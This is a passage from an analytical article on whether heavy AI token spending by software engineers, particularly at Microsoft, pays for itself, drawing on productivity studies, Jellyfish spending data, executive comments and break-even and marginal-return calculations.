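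Releases aren't a perfect measure of value either. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces and found a moderate rise in new apps, but no increase in total use of new apps in the first three months after release. This finding may apply less to Microsoft, because the study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, such as an internal tool that saves 100 colleagues an hour each.

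Extra code can also cause work later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by Hao He and colleagues, studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor. According to the summary in *Agentic Much?* (2026), the projects moved faster for the first two months, but their code became more complex and automated checks produced more warnings. The gain in speed had disappeared by the third month. Microsoft's engineers kept their gain for longer, possibly because they had newer tools, but the study of those engineers did not measure the quality of the code they merged.

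Data on whether code survives is worse. Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, reported that code churn, the number of lines deleted relative to lines added, rose 861 percent where AI adoption was high, according to AIChief. If developers used to delete ten lines for every 100 they added, they would now delete about 96. That would be alarming if they were removing recent mistakes, but they may also be clearing out old code they never had time to deal with. AIChief doesn't distinguish between the two.

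People who use AI seem to recognize that it increases their speed more than the value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to Angels Den. If AI lets a researcher build a chart in one hour instead of 20, the work is 20 times as fast, but if the researcher would never have spent 20 hours on it, the gain is only the value of the chart. About 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most.

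Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants. A typical study used only five of them.

### What heavier spenders produce

Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' output and token costs, has directly compared spending with merged pull requests. Its *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) analyzed 12,000 developers at 200 companies in the first quarter of 2026, using Claude's list prices.

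| Developers | Token spending in the quarter | Merged pull requests | Average cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-spending fifth | $3 | 11 | $0.27 |
| Highest-spending fifth | $1,822 | 23 | $79 |

(Jellyfish itself gives $0.28 and $89, presumably because it averages the figures in a different way.)

The heaviest spenders merged about twice as many pull requests as the lightest. Jellyfish concludes that extreme use isn't cost-effective, but its numbers don't support that very well. The heaviest spenders spent $1,819 more and merged 12 more pull requests, so each extra one cost about $152, or roughly the cost of an hour of an engineer's time. The lightest spenders merged one for about every 47 working hours, so the extra spending was good value if the tokens caused the difference.

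The extra tokens may have caused only some of the gap in merged pull requests. Developers who write a lot of code need more tokens and would merge more pull requests even without AI. If half of the gap would have existed anyway, each pull request added by the extra tokens cost about $303, which is still cheap if the code is useful.

A later Jellyfish report, covering the first half of 2026, gives less support for heavy spending. It divides users at 324 companies into five equal groups, from lowest to highest token use. The first 0.7 million tokens were associated with almost 11 pull requests per million tokens, but each step to a higher group was associated with less than one per million additional tokens. Users in the fourth group merged fewer pull requests than those in the third. Higher token use probably didn't make anyone less productive, since the groups contain different people doing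 different work.

According to Jellyfish, returns start to diminish at two million tokens per user per month, but Microsoft's managers shouldn't use that figure as a limit. The 40-call session in the earlier examples uses more than three million tokens, and an earlier Jellyfish study put the median user at 51 million a month. The two studies evidently count tokens differently.

### The case for spending heavily

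Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for heavy AI spending in March 2026, when he said on the All-In podcast that an engineer who earns $500,000 should use at least $250,000 worth of tokens a year. If the engineer used only $5,000 worth, he would "go ape something else", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"*. Huang compared such an engineer to a chip designer who insists on using pencil and paper instead of design software. When the hosts asked whether Nvidia was spending about $2 billion a year on tokens for its engineers, he answered, "We're trying to", according to Buntz (2026), *Nvidia CEO says elite engineers and AI researchers should spend at least*.

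By Huang's standard, most of the Microsoft employees in the spreadsheet hardly use AI. Median spending is about $3,900 a year overall and about $12,700 in CoreAI. The person who reported spending $28,000 would be well above Huang's minimum, at an annual rate of $365,000.

Huang mainly argues that AI lets people take on more ambitious work. He says people at Nvidia no longer worry that a project is too hard, will take too long or needs too many people. If an engineer with agents can do a job that used to need a team of five, tokens worth half a salary are cheap. Some of the Microsoft engineers surveyed by Murphy-Hill and colleagues described smaller examples. One had split a huge test project into five files, which the engineer would never have attempted before.

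The comparison with design software is a good argument for using AI, but not for setting a minimum amount to spend on it. Nobody judges chip designers by how many hours their software runs. If an engineer's work is worth the $500,000 the company pays for it, Huang's $250,000 in tokens would have to make that work 50 percent more valuable to break even. The 24 percent gain in merged pull requests at Microsoft would justify spending $120,000, and only if the value of the work rose by the same percentage.

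Buntz estimates that only 2 to 5 percent of US software engineers earn $500,000. For an engineer with the median total pay of $190,000, Huang's ratio would mean a token budget of $95,000.

Other executives defend heavy spending but accept that some of it is wasted. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, found that his AI agent had spent $1,000 in one weekend. He said the benefits still outweigh such losses because Maxio can now grow without hiring at the same rate (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*). Scott Wu, whose company Cognition makes coding agents, called tokenmaxxing "directionally correct" but said some people had gotten carried away (Fortune, 2026). He wants companies to look at revenue, efficiency and savings instead.

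*Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) suggests that high token use can also help a company find employees who may have developed methods they could teach their colleagues. Conaway, who works on DORA, Google's research programme on software teams, thinks the harms of token leaderboards outweigh this benefit.

Some executives doubt that they are getting enough for their AI spending. Uber's chief operating officer said AI costs were becoming "harder to justify", according to Axios. Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, told Axios that most people automate the tasks they dislike, not the ones most valuable to the company.

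### When $1,000 a month pays for itself

The simplest test of an AI bill is whether it saves enough of the engineer's time:

Break-even hours = monthly spending ÷ cost of an hour of the engineer's time

If an employee's time costs $150 an hour, $1,000 a month of AI spending pays for itself if it saves about 6.7 hours a month. The table applies the same rate to other amounts, assuming 160 working hours in four weeks.

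| Spending over four weeks | Hours it must save | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| $134 (customer and partner median) | 0.9 | 0.6% |
| $300 (overall median) | 2.0 | 1.3% |
| $975 (CoreAI median) | 6.5 | 4.1% |
| $1,000 | 6.7 | 4.2% |
| $3,000 | 20.0 | 12.5% |
| $28,000 (highest entry) | 186.7 | 117% |

The median employee needs to save only half an hour a week to justify their AI spending, which seems easy. The person who spent $28,000 can't justify it by saving their own time, because they don't work enough hours. Their agents would have to do work that several people would otherwise have done, or something valuable that nobody would have attempted.

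Judging by the studies, CoreAI's median AI spending roughly breaks even under pessimistic assumptions. METR's lower estimate, a 4 percent saving, would save 6.4 hours for an engineer who codes all month. Microsoft's 24 percent gain in pull requests would be worth $5,760 a month if every pull request were equally valuable. On GitHub, however, releases rose by only a fifth as much as pull requests in percentage terms. If the same applied at Microsoft, the gain would be worth about $1,150, which covers a bill of $975 but not one of $3,000. This calculation is crude because it applies one group of developers' ratio to another, but it suggests that ordinary use pays for itself more reliably than very heavy use.

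Saved time is worth $150 an hour only if the engineer does something useful with it. TNW has reported that workers mostly waste the hours AI saves them. If half of the saved time is wasted, an engineer who spends $1,000 has to save 13.3 hours to break even. The engineer can save less time and still break even if the dashboard overstates Microsoft's own cost. If Microsoft has spare servers, Sol use listed at $1,000 might cost the company only $200, which 80 minutes of saved time would cover if none of it were wasted.

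Engineers' own estimates of the hours they save are also unreliable. The developers in METR's study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Detailed records help but can still overstate the gain. METR (2026) used transcripts to estimate that Claude Code made seven of its staff 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks where they used it. The researcher believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower, partly because people choose different tasks when they have an agent.

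### Average and marginal return

The break-even test shows whether a company's whole AI bill was worthwhile, based on the average return, which is total value divided by total spending. It doesn't show whether the last part of the spending was worthwhile. That depends on the marginal return, the extra value from that last part, which is what Nadella's remark about matching the gain to the cost of a token concerns.

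Suppose a team of ten engineers spends $10,000 on AI in a month. Nine of them spend $300 each and save ten hours each, worth $13,500 in total at $150 an hour. The tenth spends $7,300 on prototypes that nobody wants. The time saved is worth $3,500 more than the team spent, so a manager who sees only the totals would be pleased, even though the team could have saved the same hours for $2,700.

This is why a company can truthfully report a good return on AI and still have a lot of waste. The larger the benefit from ordinary use, the more waste it can offset. Parikh's policy is also consistent, since he could believe that AI was paying for itself and still want engineers to stop tokenmaxxing.

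A low average return can also mislead. Suppose an agent needs $3,000 to move 40 services off an old system, and the company saves nothing until it can switch that system off. After $2,700, the average return is zero, but the last $300 would bring all the savings. A manager who stopped the spending at that point would waste the $2,700.

### How Microsoft could test "impact per token"

Tokens are a poor unit for this test. According to Jellyfish, cached input makes up 96 percent of coding agents' tokens and the model's output only 0.4 percent, but output accounts for 16 percent of the bill. An engineer could therefore raise impact per token by cutting cheap cached input without saving much money. Impact per dollar would be a better measure and would also allow comparisons between models with different prices.

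Microsoft would then have to define impact. Conaway recommends measuring the cost of each accepted change and the share of code that developers have to redo, alongside standard measures of software delivery. Microsoft could also check whether a change is still in use after 90 days, how long colleagues spent reviewing it, and whether customers use the feature. It should choose the measures before seeing the results. It should also keep them out of performance reviews, or engineers will work to improve the numbers.

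The most convincing test would be to give teams different budgets at random. Nobody would have to work without AI, so Microsoft would avoid much of the problem that spoiled METR's second trial. Randomizing whole teams would be better than randomizing individuals, because colleagues share tools and copy one another's habits.

The table shows what Microsoft might find if each team used its full budget. The results are invented.

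| Monthly budget per engineer | Lasting changes per engineer | Average cost per change | Cost of each extra change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 10.0 | $30 | – |
| $1,000 | 11.0 | $91 | $700 |
| $3,000 | 11.2 | $268 | $10,000 |

Raising spending from $1,000 to $3,000 buys only a fifth of an additional lasting change, so Microsoft should pay for that step only if a lasting change is worth more than $10,000. It should pay for the step from $300 to $1,000 if one is worth more than $700. The average cost doesn't show this difference. Even at $3,000 it is $268 per change, which looks reasonable because an engineer's time on each change probably costs far more.

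Microsoft already has much of the data for such a test. Murphy-Hill and colleagues could match tool use, pull requests and personnel records for tens of thousands of engineers, so the test would mainly need to add each person's spending and a measure of code quality. Comparing output before and after the August memo would be much less informative. Microsoft changed the default model for all its engineers at about the same time, a month after the division budgets began, so the comparison couldn't separate the effect of the spending limits from that of the new default.
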